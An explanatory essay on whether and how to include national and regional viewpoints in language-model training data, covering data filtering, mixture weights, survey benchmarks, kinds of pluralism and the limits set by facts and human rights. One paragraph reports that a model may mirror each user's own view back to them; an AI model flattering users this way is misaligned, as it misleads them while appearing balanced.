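# Pluralism in training data for language models: whether to include national and regional viewpoints, and how

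## How a model takes up viewpoints from text, and what a developer can do about it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of text, the corpus, much of which comes from the public web. Some of the people who wrote that text live under governments that control the press, and a few languages and countries supplied far more of it than the rest. The writers' viewpoints pass in some form into the model's answers about history, religion, borders and politics. The debate over pluralism in training data is about whether developers should keep national and regional viewpoints in the corpus, remove them as bias, or keep them and mark whose they are.

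### From counts to probabilities

Take an island that two states, A and B, both claim, and the unfinished sentence "The island belongs to". Suppose the corpus contains this sentence 1,000 times, and the next word is A in 770 cases and B in 230. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really follows becomes a little more probable. The penalty on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. If p is the probability of A and 1 − p that of B, the total penalty is

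−770 log p − 230 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 770/1,000, or 0.77. Ownership of the island appears nowhere in the formula. A system that picks its words at random according to these probabilities will answer A about three times in four, and one that always picks the likeliest word will answer A every time, so a majority in the corpus can become unanimity in the answers.

In real corpora, the claim appears in thousands of wordings, and which country it names depends on the words before it. After "The foreign ministry of B repeated that the island belongs to", nearly every text continues with B, and the model learns this pattern too.

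Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, ran an experiment close to the island case. They invented 2,000 people, wrote two conflicting biographies for half of them, and used the biographies for continued pretraining (further next-word training on added text) of four existing models. When a prompt broke off at "University of", GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of 0.43 to one university and 0.41 to the other. A copy trained on only one biography per person assigned 0.66 to the single answer. They also worded each prompt in five ways. Each university ranked first at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and for 65 to 69% in the other three models. A model can therefore retain both accounts, and the wording of the question may determine which one a user gets.

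A true account may have no advantage over a consistent false one that appears equally often in the training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In a model of 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correct solution received 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but about half when they all followed one false rule. When the consistent error made up 60% of the text, it received a higher probability than the correct solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% of pairs when it made up 80% of the text. Krestnikov also swapped names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and found no preference for the originals. Two countries' conflicting accounts of an island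 are each consistent in this sense, so a model would probably favor whichever appears more often. This is an extrapolation, because Krestnikov tested no political text and the largest model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

How often a viewpoint appears in the training data also matters. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) models the chance of recalling a fact as a power function of how often the fact appears in training, and a viewpoint found on only a handful of pages may hardly appear in the model's answers.

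### From web page to answer

The counts in the island example result from many engineering decisions. Companies rarely document theirs in full, so open datasets give the clearest view of how such decisions are made. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they built a corpus of 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages from almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

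A corpus can lose viewpoints during crawling, before anyone has looked at a page. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away by listing them in a file named robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined 4,079 sites that a rating organisation had classed as reputable news or as misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The study sorted sites by reliability, not by country, but the same mechanism affects national viewpoints, because a country's views reach the corpus through the outlets that admit crawlers.

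Next, a classifier assigns each page a language. If it has no label for a language, pages in that language are either discarded or labelled as another. An older classifier in common use has labels for 176 languages, while the one Penedo and colleagues chose has 1,880. Language classifiers can also remove English pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had made them and where, then ran ten common filters over the sites' English text. One language identifier removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages contained foreign names that the software mistook for another language, and others did contain text in two languages.

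The quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which pages are good enough to keep, is among the steps that remove the most text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a filter that scored writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and dropped any page that fell short on a single score, reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Such classifiers partly favour style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. All three classifiers they tried gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and between 5 and 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. These classifiers learn from ratings produced by another language model, so one model's ratings affect which pages the next model is trained on. A regional viewpoint is more likely to be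 kept if it appears in encyclopaedias and polished articles than if it appears in forum posts. The size of the difference between regions depends on the filter. In the data of Lucy and colleagues, simple rules about length and repetition removed 26% of Northern European pages and 31% of Eastern Asian ones, a much smaller gap than the language identifier produced.

Deduplication removes near-copies. Penedo and colleagues grouped pages that shared many five-word sequences and kept one page per group. They did this before filtering, though most developers do it afterwards. If 300 newspapers reprint one agency report on the island, only one copy remains. This reduces the extra weight a viewpoint gets from repetition, but only when the text is nearly identical. If 300 articles make the same claim in different words, they all remain. The team also recorded the size of each group and later used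 it, together with quality signals, to decide which pages to repeat in training. This gives widely copied text some of its weight back.

Then come the mixture weights, the shares of training text that a developer draws from each language, country or source. Suppose the 1,000 island sentences consist of 800 from outlets in A, which name A 95% of the time, and 200 from outlets in B, which name A 5% of the time. The model's probability for A is

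0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the developer keeps the same set of texts but shows the model every text from B four times, the two sources have equal weight and the probability falls to 0.50.

Engineers usually choose all these settings by their effect on test scores. Penedo and colleagues compared options by training models with 1.46 billion parameters and testing them on reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. A model could score well on all of these tests even if a setting had removed much of the text written from one country's perspective.

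Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training uses example answers, ratings and graded tasks to make it a better one. At this stage, a developer can teach the model to reply that both states claim the island, regardless of the 0.77 figure. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide the model, and that managers and clients often decide which values those annotators should favour.

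A model can also take up viewpoints after training, because many assistants search the web while answering and place the pages they find in the model's prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that statements in a prompt, true or false, shift a model's answers. On value questions from an international survey, statements that opposed the model's unprompted answer had the largest effect. A balanced corpus therefore offers limited protection if the search returns only one side's pages. The robots.txt files matter here too, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that between 40 and 50% of reputable news sites also bar ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users.

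### Language, country, culture, government and population

Discussions of national viewpoints often confuse five things: the language of a text, the country it comes from, the culture it reflects, the position of a government, and the opinions of a population. Developers can identify the language from the text alone, so they tend to use it as a proxy for the other four.

Spanish shows how poorly that works. It is an official language in some twenty countries, and even its vocabulary shifts between them: *choclo* means corn in much of the region and dentures in parts of Central America, as *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) notes. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, in the example of *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), and the three differ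 in their beliefs about health and in the care available to them. The mismatch runs the other way in Luxembourg, one country with three official languages, where, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025), French alone serves for law. The other eight pairs come apart as well:

| Pair | A case |
|---|---|
| Language and government position | Saudi Arabia and Qatar share Arabic, yet the Saudi government cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. |
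| Language and population's opinions | Uruguayans and Guatemalans both answer surveys in Spanish, and religion matters far less to Uruguayans. |
| Country and culture | Kurdish communities live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. |
| Country and government position | The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again after Trump's return. |
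| Country and population's opinions | Most people living in Qatar are foreign nationals, so residents and citizens may give different answers. |
| Culture and government position | Iranian officials have long discouraged the fire festival before the Persian new year, which families still celebrate. |
| Culture and population's opinions | Ireland has a strong Catholic tradition, and two-thirds of its voters chose to lift the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. |
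| Government position and population's opinions | Spain's government backed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, while about nine in ten Spaniards opposed it. |

More text in a language does not guarantee that a model handles every country's variety of it. Mexican Spanish has more speakers than any other variety of Spanish, but *It's the same but not the same* (2025) found that nine models did poorly on the Spanish of Mexico and Central America. GPT-4o answered 21 of 30 questions correctly, and a model built specifically for Spanish and English answered 12. Corpus size alone also does not predict how well a model matches a population's opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found a surprisingly close match between the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and respondents in Slovakia and Mongolia, and suggests that text from neighbouring countries or in other languages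 may have made up for the shortage of local text.

Researchers disagree on how far a model's cultural assumptions depend on the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that asking the same question in another language changes the cultural context of the answer. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that the values of American and Chinese models resembled those of the developer's country and generally did not change significantly with the language of the prompt. These findings may be compatible, because the first paper looked at cultural content and knowledge while the second scored values. Prompting a model in Hindi, for example, could make it mention Indian customs without changing its underlying values.

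### The World Values Survey

To find out whose opinions a model expresses, researchers need a record of what people think. They most often use the World Values Survey, which has covered over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981 on subjects such as national identity, trust, democracy, immigration and gender equality (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories (GESIS, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*). An eighth began in January 2024 and should run through 2026 (Center for Political Studies, *WVS World Values Survey*). Researchers who compare a 2026 model with the seventh wave are therefore using answers that are four to nine years old.

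The World Values Survey samples adult residents regardless of nationality, citizenship or language, and aims for an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than 2 million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. Its results describe populations, but don't directly describe governments or languages.

Many studies of models reduce these answers to a point on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries along two axes. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators, according to a summary hosted by KTH, the technical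 university in Stockholm.

Two numbers convey a lot about a country, but a single point on the map hides all disagreement within it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) treats countries with one culture and countries with several as separate groups, and finds that pooling cultures changes the pattern of consensus in models' answers. The map also reflects a viewpoint. As populations grow richer and better educated, they tend to move towards its secular and self-expressive corner. The World Values Survey calls this move an "emancipatory moral progression", but people who hold traditional values might well call it a loss. The map also has no bearing on who owns the island, so researchers need other tests for territorial claims and accounts of wars.

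### Four options

A developer who has pages from both A and B can exclude the contested material, include it unchanged, include it with labels, or train separate models. The case for each option depends on accuracy, fairness and the risk of propaganda, but the effects on the island sentence are easy to work out.

Exclusion can mean dropping every page about the dispute, or every page from certain outlets or countries. The model will still complete the sentence, but its probabilities will depend on whatever the filter missed, such as shipping notices, hotel listings and map captions, which also need a country's name.

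A developer who makes no decision on the matter ends up mixing texts without labels. This gives the 0.77 in the example, or a different figure if the mixture weights change.

Labelling by origin keeps both sets of pages and marks where each page comes from, for instance with a line at the top that names the outlet and its country. The model can then learn two probabilities for A, 0.95 after a label from A and 0.05 after a label from B, and a user can ask for either account. If a question has no label, the probability may return to something close to the 0.77, so the developer still has to choose a default. A label that names only a country also doesn't show whether the text gives the government's position, a regional custom or one columnist's opinion.

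With separate models, one learns from A's pages and the other from B's. Each gives its own side's answer with high probability, and the decision becomes who receives which model. Developers can make both from one base model by continuing to pretrain a separate copy on each country's text. The mismatch between language borders and national borders causes problems here too. According to a 2024 article in The Conversation, a French model would represent France more than other French-speaking regions, and a separate model for each regional dialect would perform poorly where little text in that dialect is online.

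## The arguments for including, excluding or labelling national viewpoints

The literary scholar Ted Underwood has argued for something close to labelling by origin. Underwood (2021), in *Latent spaces of culture*, and again in *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, was answering a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who held that language models stitch words together without any access to meaning. Historians, Underwood replied, routinely find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and political trends that no single author planned, and a language model captures collective patterns of the same sort. In outline, the argument goes:

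1. A language model represents the practices of particular cultures, such as their styles and stock explanations.
2. Every culture belongs to a time and a place, so a model of culture always omits something and always has some bias.
3. People who use the model therefore need to know whose practices it represents.
4. Training a separate large model for every perspective costs more than most universities can pay.
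5. So researchers should build single models that can "associate each statement or prediction they make with a social vantage point".

Underwood names nationality and place of publication as two such vantage points. The essay cites an earlier experiment that attached a date to every text so that a model could answer differently for different years.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If every corpus is biased, the most a developer can offer is a model whose bias users can see. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models with markets, which pass on what many people know but leave out some things, such as the harm from carbon emissions, until a government intervenes. But bias comes in degrees. The island model can give A a probability of 0.77 or 0.50 depending on the mixture weights, so reducing bias may still be worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate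 it.

Underwood also concedes that historians have an easier task than companies. Historians want to compare perspectives, so they can respond to a biased corpus by building others with different biases. A company that uses a model in web search has to present one picture of the world that many audiences will accept, without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minorities. Underwood calls this a delicate balancing act and doesn't explain how to do it. Only experiments on the pretraining text can show whether models learn to use labels of this kind.

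Accuracy is another argument for inclusion, and it should persuade even a developer with no interest in pluralism. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) says that models often describe a country as outsiders see it, and that outsiders get things wrong. In its invented example, an 11-year-old Romanian asks for male role models and the model suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, on the grounds that his regime had a lasting impact. Including more text by Romanians might well prevent that answer. It might also expose the model to disagreement among Romanians, because many of them tell pollsters that Ceauşescu was a good leader.

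A more robust example comes from two opponents of pluralism about values, Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. Someone asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a country. The model has to assume some legal system, and a model trained mostly on American legal text may assume American law. Kazeev and Phan want the model to use clues about the user's location or, better, to ask. They apply the same reasoning to career advice that presumes individualism and to advice on old age that ignores how much a culture relies on family. In their view such advice is simply incompetent, and a model can't avoid giving it unless it has learned how people in other places live.

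Mihalcea and colleagues also worry about the longer term. Humans have prospered by learning from one another across cultures, and a few very large models could replace that variety with a homogenised body of knowledge. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, calls this the automation of cultural hegemony. Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, held that ruling groups keep power partly by making their own outlook pass for common sense. This prediction about homogenisation is harder to check than the contract example because it concerns whole societies.

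### Filtering as debiasing

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the opposite policy in a 2024 paper on its V2 model. It reported filtering out contentious content, "such as values influenced by regional cultures", so that the model would not show "unnecessary subjective biases". Colville quotes the passage in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a newsletter of the China Media Project. DeepSeek's only example of such biases comes from American culture.

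The sentence compresses an argument, which in full might read:

1. A model that people in many countries use should not take sides on contested values.
2. Web text favours the values of the regions that wrote most of it.
3. Removing passages that express regional values removes this bias.
4. So developers should remove them.

Colville accepts something like the second premise, and calls the dominance of Western content online a problematic bias in itself. The third premise is the problem, because separating regional values from the rest requires a standard of what is not regional, and every value has a region where people hold it more strongly than elsewhere. Chinese rules on training data call for "objectivity", which Colville expects will in practice mean whatever the Communist Party says is objective. Colville also infers that DeepSeek's developers will treat human rights as a value inflated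 by American bias, though the quoted sentence doesn't mention human rights. An American company would be doing the same thing if it regarded its own country's law on free speech as neutral and Germany's ban on Holocaust denial as a regional peculiarity.

A filter that applies a lopsided standard can make a model more partisan, even if the developer sincerely describes it as debiasing. In the island example, suppose reviewers in A supply the examples from which the filter learns what counts as contentious. They see A's claim as ordinary geography and B's as politics, so the filter removes 10% of the 770 sentences that name A and 90% of the 230 that name B. That leaves 693 sentences naming A and 23 naming B, which raises the model's probability for A from 0.77 to 0.97.

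A defender of exclusion could answer that the filter should treat both sides alike by dropping every statement about who owns the island. This avoids the lopsidedness, but the model then can't explain the dispute to anyone who asks. Colville notes that diverse sources also make a model sharper. A stated policy against regional values also doesn't guarantee that a model will make no national claims. Colville tried a model that a Californian company had built on DeepSeek's and retrained to reduce its bias towards the Party. It still stated as fact, in Chinese and in English, that Taiwan had been Chinese territory since ancient times. No evidence links that answer to the filter in particular, but a user who had read only DeepSeek's sentence about debiasing would not have expected it.

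### Three kinds of pluralism

People who favour inclusion want different things from the finished model. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) separated three aims that earlier work had tended to treat as one. The question of whether grown children should bring their ageing parents to live with them illustrates the differences.

Under **Overton pluralism**, one answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. An answer about caring for one's parents, for example, would include the duty to them, their wish for independence and the case for paid care. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable in politics. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable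 if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

Overton pluralism requires finding out which views fall within the Overton window. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put 60 questions to eight models and worked with a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States to score how much of the range of viewpoints the models covered. The score therefore measures coverage of American views. A view that is common in Jordan but rare in Ohio would hardly count, so Overton pluralism across countries requires a sample from each of them. Overton-pluralistic answers have become easier to produce. An earlier system combined a general model, several models for particular communities and another model to merge their outputs, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for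 Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce such answers on its own.

Under **steerable pluralism**, the model answers from a stated viewpoint on request. The answer has to follow from the requested attribute, such as "a Confucian" or "a Swedish social worker". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a change in the answer is not enough, because a model can respond to the word "Confucian" with a caricature. Developers also have to decide which attributes to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues would rule out some, such as hate speech.

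Steering can also happen without anyone asking for it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model may express many views across all its users while still reflecting each user's own view back at them. Nationalists in countries A and B would then each have their views confirmed, but a researcher who pooled their conversations would find the model balanced.

Under **distributional pluralism**, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes the condition as

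P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of answer y to question x, P_H is the share of people who give that answer, and g is the reference group. Researchers who simulate a survey need exactly this. For advice it is odd. If 60% of a population think that parents should move in, three users in five will hear that they should and two will hear the opposite, by luck of the draw. Harmful opinions also come out in proportion to their popularity, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They ask, too, which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open.

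Each of these aims depends on the training corpus differently. Training a model to predict the next word pushes it towards the frequencies in its text, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest more pretraining text from the target population as one route to distributional pluralism. The match can only be rough, because how often a view appears in text is not the same as how many people hold it. For Overton pluralism, every reasonable view must appear often enough for the model to learn it, but the proportions don't matter. Post-training can then teach the model to present those views together. Ziems and colleagues relay a suggestion that ordinary chat answers already do this to some extent, since long ones tend to mention several perspectives. Steerable pluralism would benefit most from labels, because they connect a viewpoint to the people who hold it.

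A single model may not be able to satisfy all of these aims at once. For example, a view that 3% of people hold might get a full paragraph in an Overton-pluralistic answer, while a distributional model would produce it in about 3% of its answers.

### Whose proportions?

Suppose 80% of the 100 million people in country A answer yes to some question about values, and 20% of the 10 million people in country B do. A developer who wants a single figure for both countries has to give A some weight w, between 0 and 1, and B the rest. The pooled share of yes is then

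0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

| How the developer weights | w | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| By population | 100/110 | 74.5% |
| Countries equally | 1/2 | 50% |
| By amount of text, if A writes 99% of it | 0.99 | 79.4% |

The formula gives A's true figure only when w is 1 and B's only when w is 0, so any weight in between gives a figure that is wrong for both countries. The 50% figure is especially misleading because readers could conclude that both societies are evenly divided, when each has a large majority and the two majorities disagree.

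Weighting by population gives each person equal influence. Weighting countries equally treats nations as equals, much as the United Nations General Assembly does, so each inhabitant of B has ten times the influence of an inhabitant of A. Weighting by amount of text has no comparable principle behind it, and is roughly what a developer gets by using web text without reweighting it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that developers often describe training on average human preferences as democratic, although averaging hides legitimate differences between groups. In the example, it hides the disagreement between the two countries, which is the most important fact about them.

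The alternative is to keep the 80% and 20% figures separate. That requires either labels in the corpus or survey data from each country, and the developer must still decide what the model tells a user who hasn't mentioned a country. An Overton-pluralistic answer handles this case best because it can present both positions and how common each is in A and in B.

### Minorities and dissidents

Keeping the countries separate also has a drawback. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a developer teaches the model that people in A say yes and people in B say no. In A, 20 million people say no, which is twice the entire population of B. Of the 28 million people in the two countries who say no, 71% live in A, the country the model associates with yes.

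One objection to labelling training data by nation is that it hides minorities and dissidents who reject the majority's outlook, who are some of the people pluralism was supposed to include. Anthropologists call the underlying mistake essentialism, which means treating a group as if all its members shared one fixed nature. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 well-known tests of models' cultural abilities and faulted several for using countries as stand-ins for cultures. One test put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another equated Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". These were tests, not training corpora, but anyone who labels billions of pages will also be tempted to substitute country for culture, since a country code is often the only information about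 origin that comes with a page.

Majority votes do similar damage within a country. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes datasets in which several people rate each text but only the most common rating is kept. In one dataset, Black annotators agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did. In research on the safety of chatbot conversations, South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation safe. A developer who publishes only one label per text discards information about these differences.

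Crude labels harm dissidents most. The Russian news site Meduza publishes from Latvia, so labelling by place of publication would put its reporting on the Kremlin under Latvia. In a country whose government controls the press, nearly all the text with the national label will be text that the government tolerates, so the government's position will be labelled as the nation's.

Defenders of national labels mostly reply that a crude category can still be useful. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves would keep the nation "as one layer among many", beside local, religious and diaspora affiliations, because it matters for regulation and for some practical inferences. They also want datasets to record where members of a culture disagree. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes national surveys and similar proxies as "partial windows", which are useful as long as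 their limits are kept in mind. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for adapting models to the values of particular countries, warns that a model risks stereotyping if it defaults to the centre of opinion in a user's country, but hides real variation if it ignores national tendencies.

Adding the outlet, its owner, the kind of author and the date would make a country label more informative, but each added field divides the text into smaller groups. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, recommend similar metadata for books, including the author's background where someone has recorded it. Two hundred countries, ten kinds of outlet and ten periods make 20,000 combinations, and for a small country most of them would contain almost no text. Since a model recalls rare material poorly, labels detailed enough to represent a minority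 fairly may leave too little text under each label for the model to learn from.

### Can a corpus represent anyone?

Some scholars think no improvement to the labels would be enough. They argue that to represent a people, a corpus would have to contain what members of that people say and mean. Much of that has never been written down or put online, and whoever selects from the rest does so from some perspective, so they conclude that a representative corpus is impossible.

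Klein and colleagues make this case from the history of archives. The records of slavery, for example, contain gaps because the people who kept them held power over the people they recorded, and a larger sample of the same records would have the same gaps. Mihalcea and colleagues report that 37% of the world's population now has limited internet access or none. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, add that culture resembles a fractal, a shape that reveals new detail however closely one looks, so collecting more data never captures all of it. They also compare a model to a flat map of the globe, which always has some distortion.

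Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, approach the question from linguistics and are more hopeful. They treat every corpus as a sample from a variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by who produced them, when and in what circumstances, such as "Scottish novels by women in the twentieth century". Once a developer has defined a variety, a sample can represent it well or badly. A few emails and conversations from Great Britain do represent British English, they write, "just not very well". The developer can improve the sample by dividing the variety into its parts and drawing texts from each.

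The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Klein, Grieve, Orlowski and their colleagues would all object to a web scrape that represents no particular group or context. Klein and colleagues reject the claim to represent everybody, and advise researchers to describe whose perspectives a dataset contains. As an example of a limited target, they mention a model that Underwood and collaborators are training entirely on nineteenth-century English writing. Grieve and colleagues want developers to state what the data should represent before collecting it, and Orlowski and colleagues recommend building for a specific cultural context.

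This suggests that labels for national viewpoints should describe only the texts sampled. A developer could draw a reasonable sample of "editorials in country B's daily newspapers, 2015 to 2025", but not of "the view of country B". Even the editorials would be a sample of texts rather than people, since one columnist may have written 2,000 of them while a whole village has written none.

Some communities may not want to be included in training data. Klein and colleagues advise developers to ask whether they have authority to use a group's knowledge, and cite Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster whose licence keeps its language data and model under Māori control. The proposal that countries supply data to the large developers instead of building their own models would raise the same problem, because a ministry that hands over a nation's text may not have the consent of the people who wrote it.

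### Official lines and matters of fact

The objections so far concern viewpoints that pluralism would leave out, but it could also create false balance through the viewpoints it includes. Governments make factual claims as well as taking positions on values, and some of those claims are false. If a pluralistic model presents every significant national position as one reasonable view among several, it makes false claims seem more credible than they are.

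Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and their definitions allow it. An answer counts as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree with it, so a falsehood could qualify by being popular. They mention two safeguards, which are further top-down restrictions and a statement of how much support or certainty each view has. The second works only if the model distinguishes support from certainty. Where a government controls the news, 80% of the public may believe the government's account of a battle, but that figure reflects what the news reported and is hardly any evidence of what happened.

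"B's government denies that its army shelled the town" can be true even if the army did shell the town. A model trained on labelled text is better able to produce attributed sentences like this one, and readers need them because the denial is itself a fact about the war. But attribution doesn't show who is right. If a model gives A's claim a probability of 0.95 after A's label, it has learned how A's outlets write. Krestnikov's small models did not favour a true account over an equally frequent and consistent false one, so there is little reason to expect a model to learn which account is true from how often each appears. To establish what happened in the town, the developer needs better evidence, such as satellite images or reporting by journalists whom neither government employs.

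Developers already use reliability as a test. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an instruction to aim at "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", quoted by TechRadar in *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. This rules out much false balance. But a source can be reliable on one matter and unreliable on another. A state news agency is an excellent source for its government's position but may be a terrible one on whether its soldiers fired. A filter that gives each outlet a single reliability score will therefore either discard the best record of the official position or admit the agency's account of the shooting.

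Kazeev and Phan would put a floor under all pluralism. In their scheme a model pursues competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They sort cultural differences into three tiers:

- **Surface conventions**, such as date formats, formality and religious holidays, where the model should simply adapt.
- **Legitimate trade-offs**, such as individualism against collectivism or growth against conservation, where it should present the range of views or fit its advice to the user's culture.
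- **Values that violate the floor**, such as the acceptance of bribery, where it should not adapt at all.

National disputes often fall into more than one tier. Reasonable people differ about who ought to govern the island, but whether A's navy landed there in a given year is a question of fact, and A's case for ownership may depend on it. A model that follows the scheme would have to separate the factual claims in A's argument from the contested ones and treat them differently. Good reference books do this, but it would be hard for a filter to do.

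Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to omit something from laws that require it to assert something false. If a law requires an omission, as European rules on the right to be forgotten do, the developer should comply as narrowly as the law allows and disclose that it has done so. If a law requires a false statement, the model may be able to decline to discuss the topic. If the law also forbids silence, the developer has to either obey and break the floor or leave the market.

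Some proposals for judging models do not clearly separate pluralism from obedience to a government. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), for example, sets out criteria for answers on issues where cultures differ. An answer fails if it treats a single mainstream viewpoint as the only truth, but it must also respect the "legal red lines" of the language region. Where the law forbids one of the mainstream viewpoints, no answer can meet both criteria, and a model that gives priority to the red lines gives up pluralism to obey the government.

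### Human rights and majority opinion

The charge of relativism is that if a model should represent the values of every population, it should also represent the denial of rights as legitimate, because large populations hold values that deny rights to some of their members. Kazeev and Phan support this with figures. Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan also cite rich countries, where 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. They argue that a system that faithfully encodes every group's prejudices offers a choice of biases instead of abolishing bias.

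Defenders of inclusion can reply that the argument uses "represent" to mean both recording that people hold a view and endorsing that view. Historians routinely record views without endorsing them. Underwood notes that their sources were participants with a stake in the conflicts they describe, and nobody takes a historian who quotes a slaveholder to be defending slavery. A lawyer preparing an asylum claim needs a model that can state where same-sex relations are a crime and how officials justify the law. If the developer had removed all such text from the training data, the model would be useless to the lawyer and her client.

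This reply answers much of the objection, because Kazeev and Phan are writing about how an assistant should behave, not what a base model should be trained on. Their demand for accuracy seems to require that a model be able to describe what people believe, including beliefs that Kazeev and Phan deplore. They oppose a model that adopts those beliefs, for example by helping a manager hire relatives because the practice is common locally.

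Next-word training does not distinguish between recording a view and endorsing it, though. If the corpus mostly expresses a prejudice instead of reporting it, the base model may express it too. Developers have to build in the difference through labels or post-training, and the reply holds only as far as they succeed. The reply also fits some kinds of pluralism better than others. An Overton-pluralistic answer can attribute each view to the people who hold it. A steerable model speaks for a view at the user's request, somewhat as an actor does. A distributional model gives the population's answers as its own, including the prejudiced ones, so it does not separate recording from endorsing. *PLURAL* asks whether a model adapted to a country's values represents the culture faithfully or reproduces harmful bias, and a distributional model can do both.

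Most defenders therefore accept a limit. Sorensen and colleagues allow restrictions on what counts as reasonable. Davani and Prabhakaran suggest that the principles of universal human rights may sometimes be a desirable baseline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission, and ChatGPT would still describe violations such as genocide and slavery as wrong under its rules, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites constitutional law as a precedent because it protects certain rights from being overridden by majorities. It criticises an experiment in which Anthropic researchers drew a model's principles from the public, because the method had no way to balance democracy against the rights of minorities. It proposes a set of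 higher principles for weighing a model's other values when they conflict.

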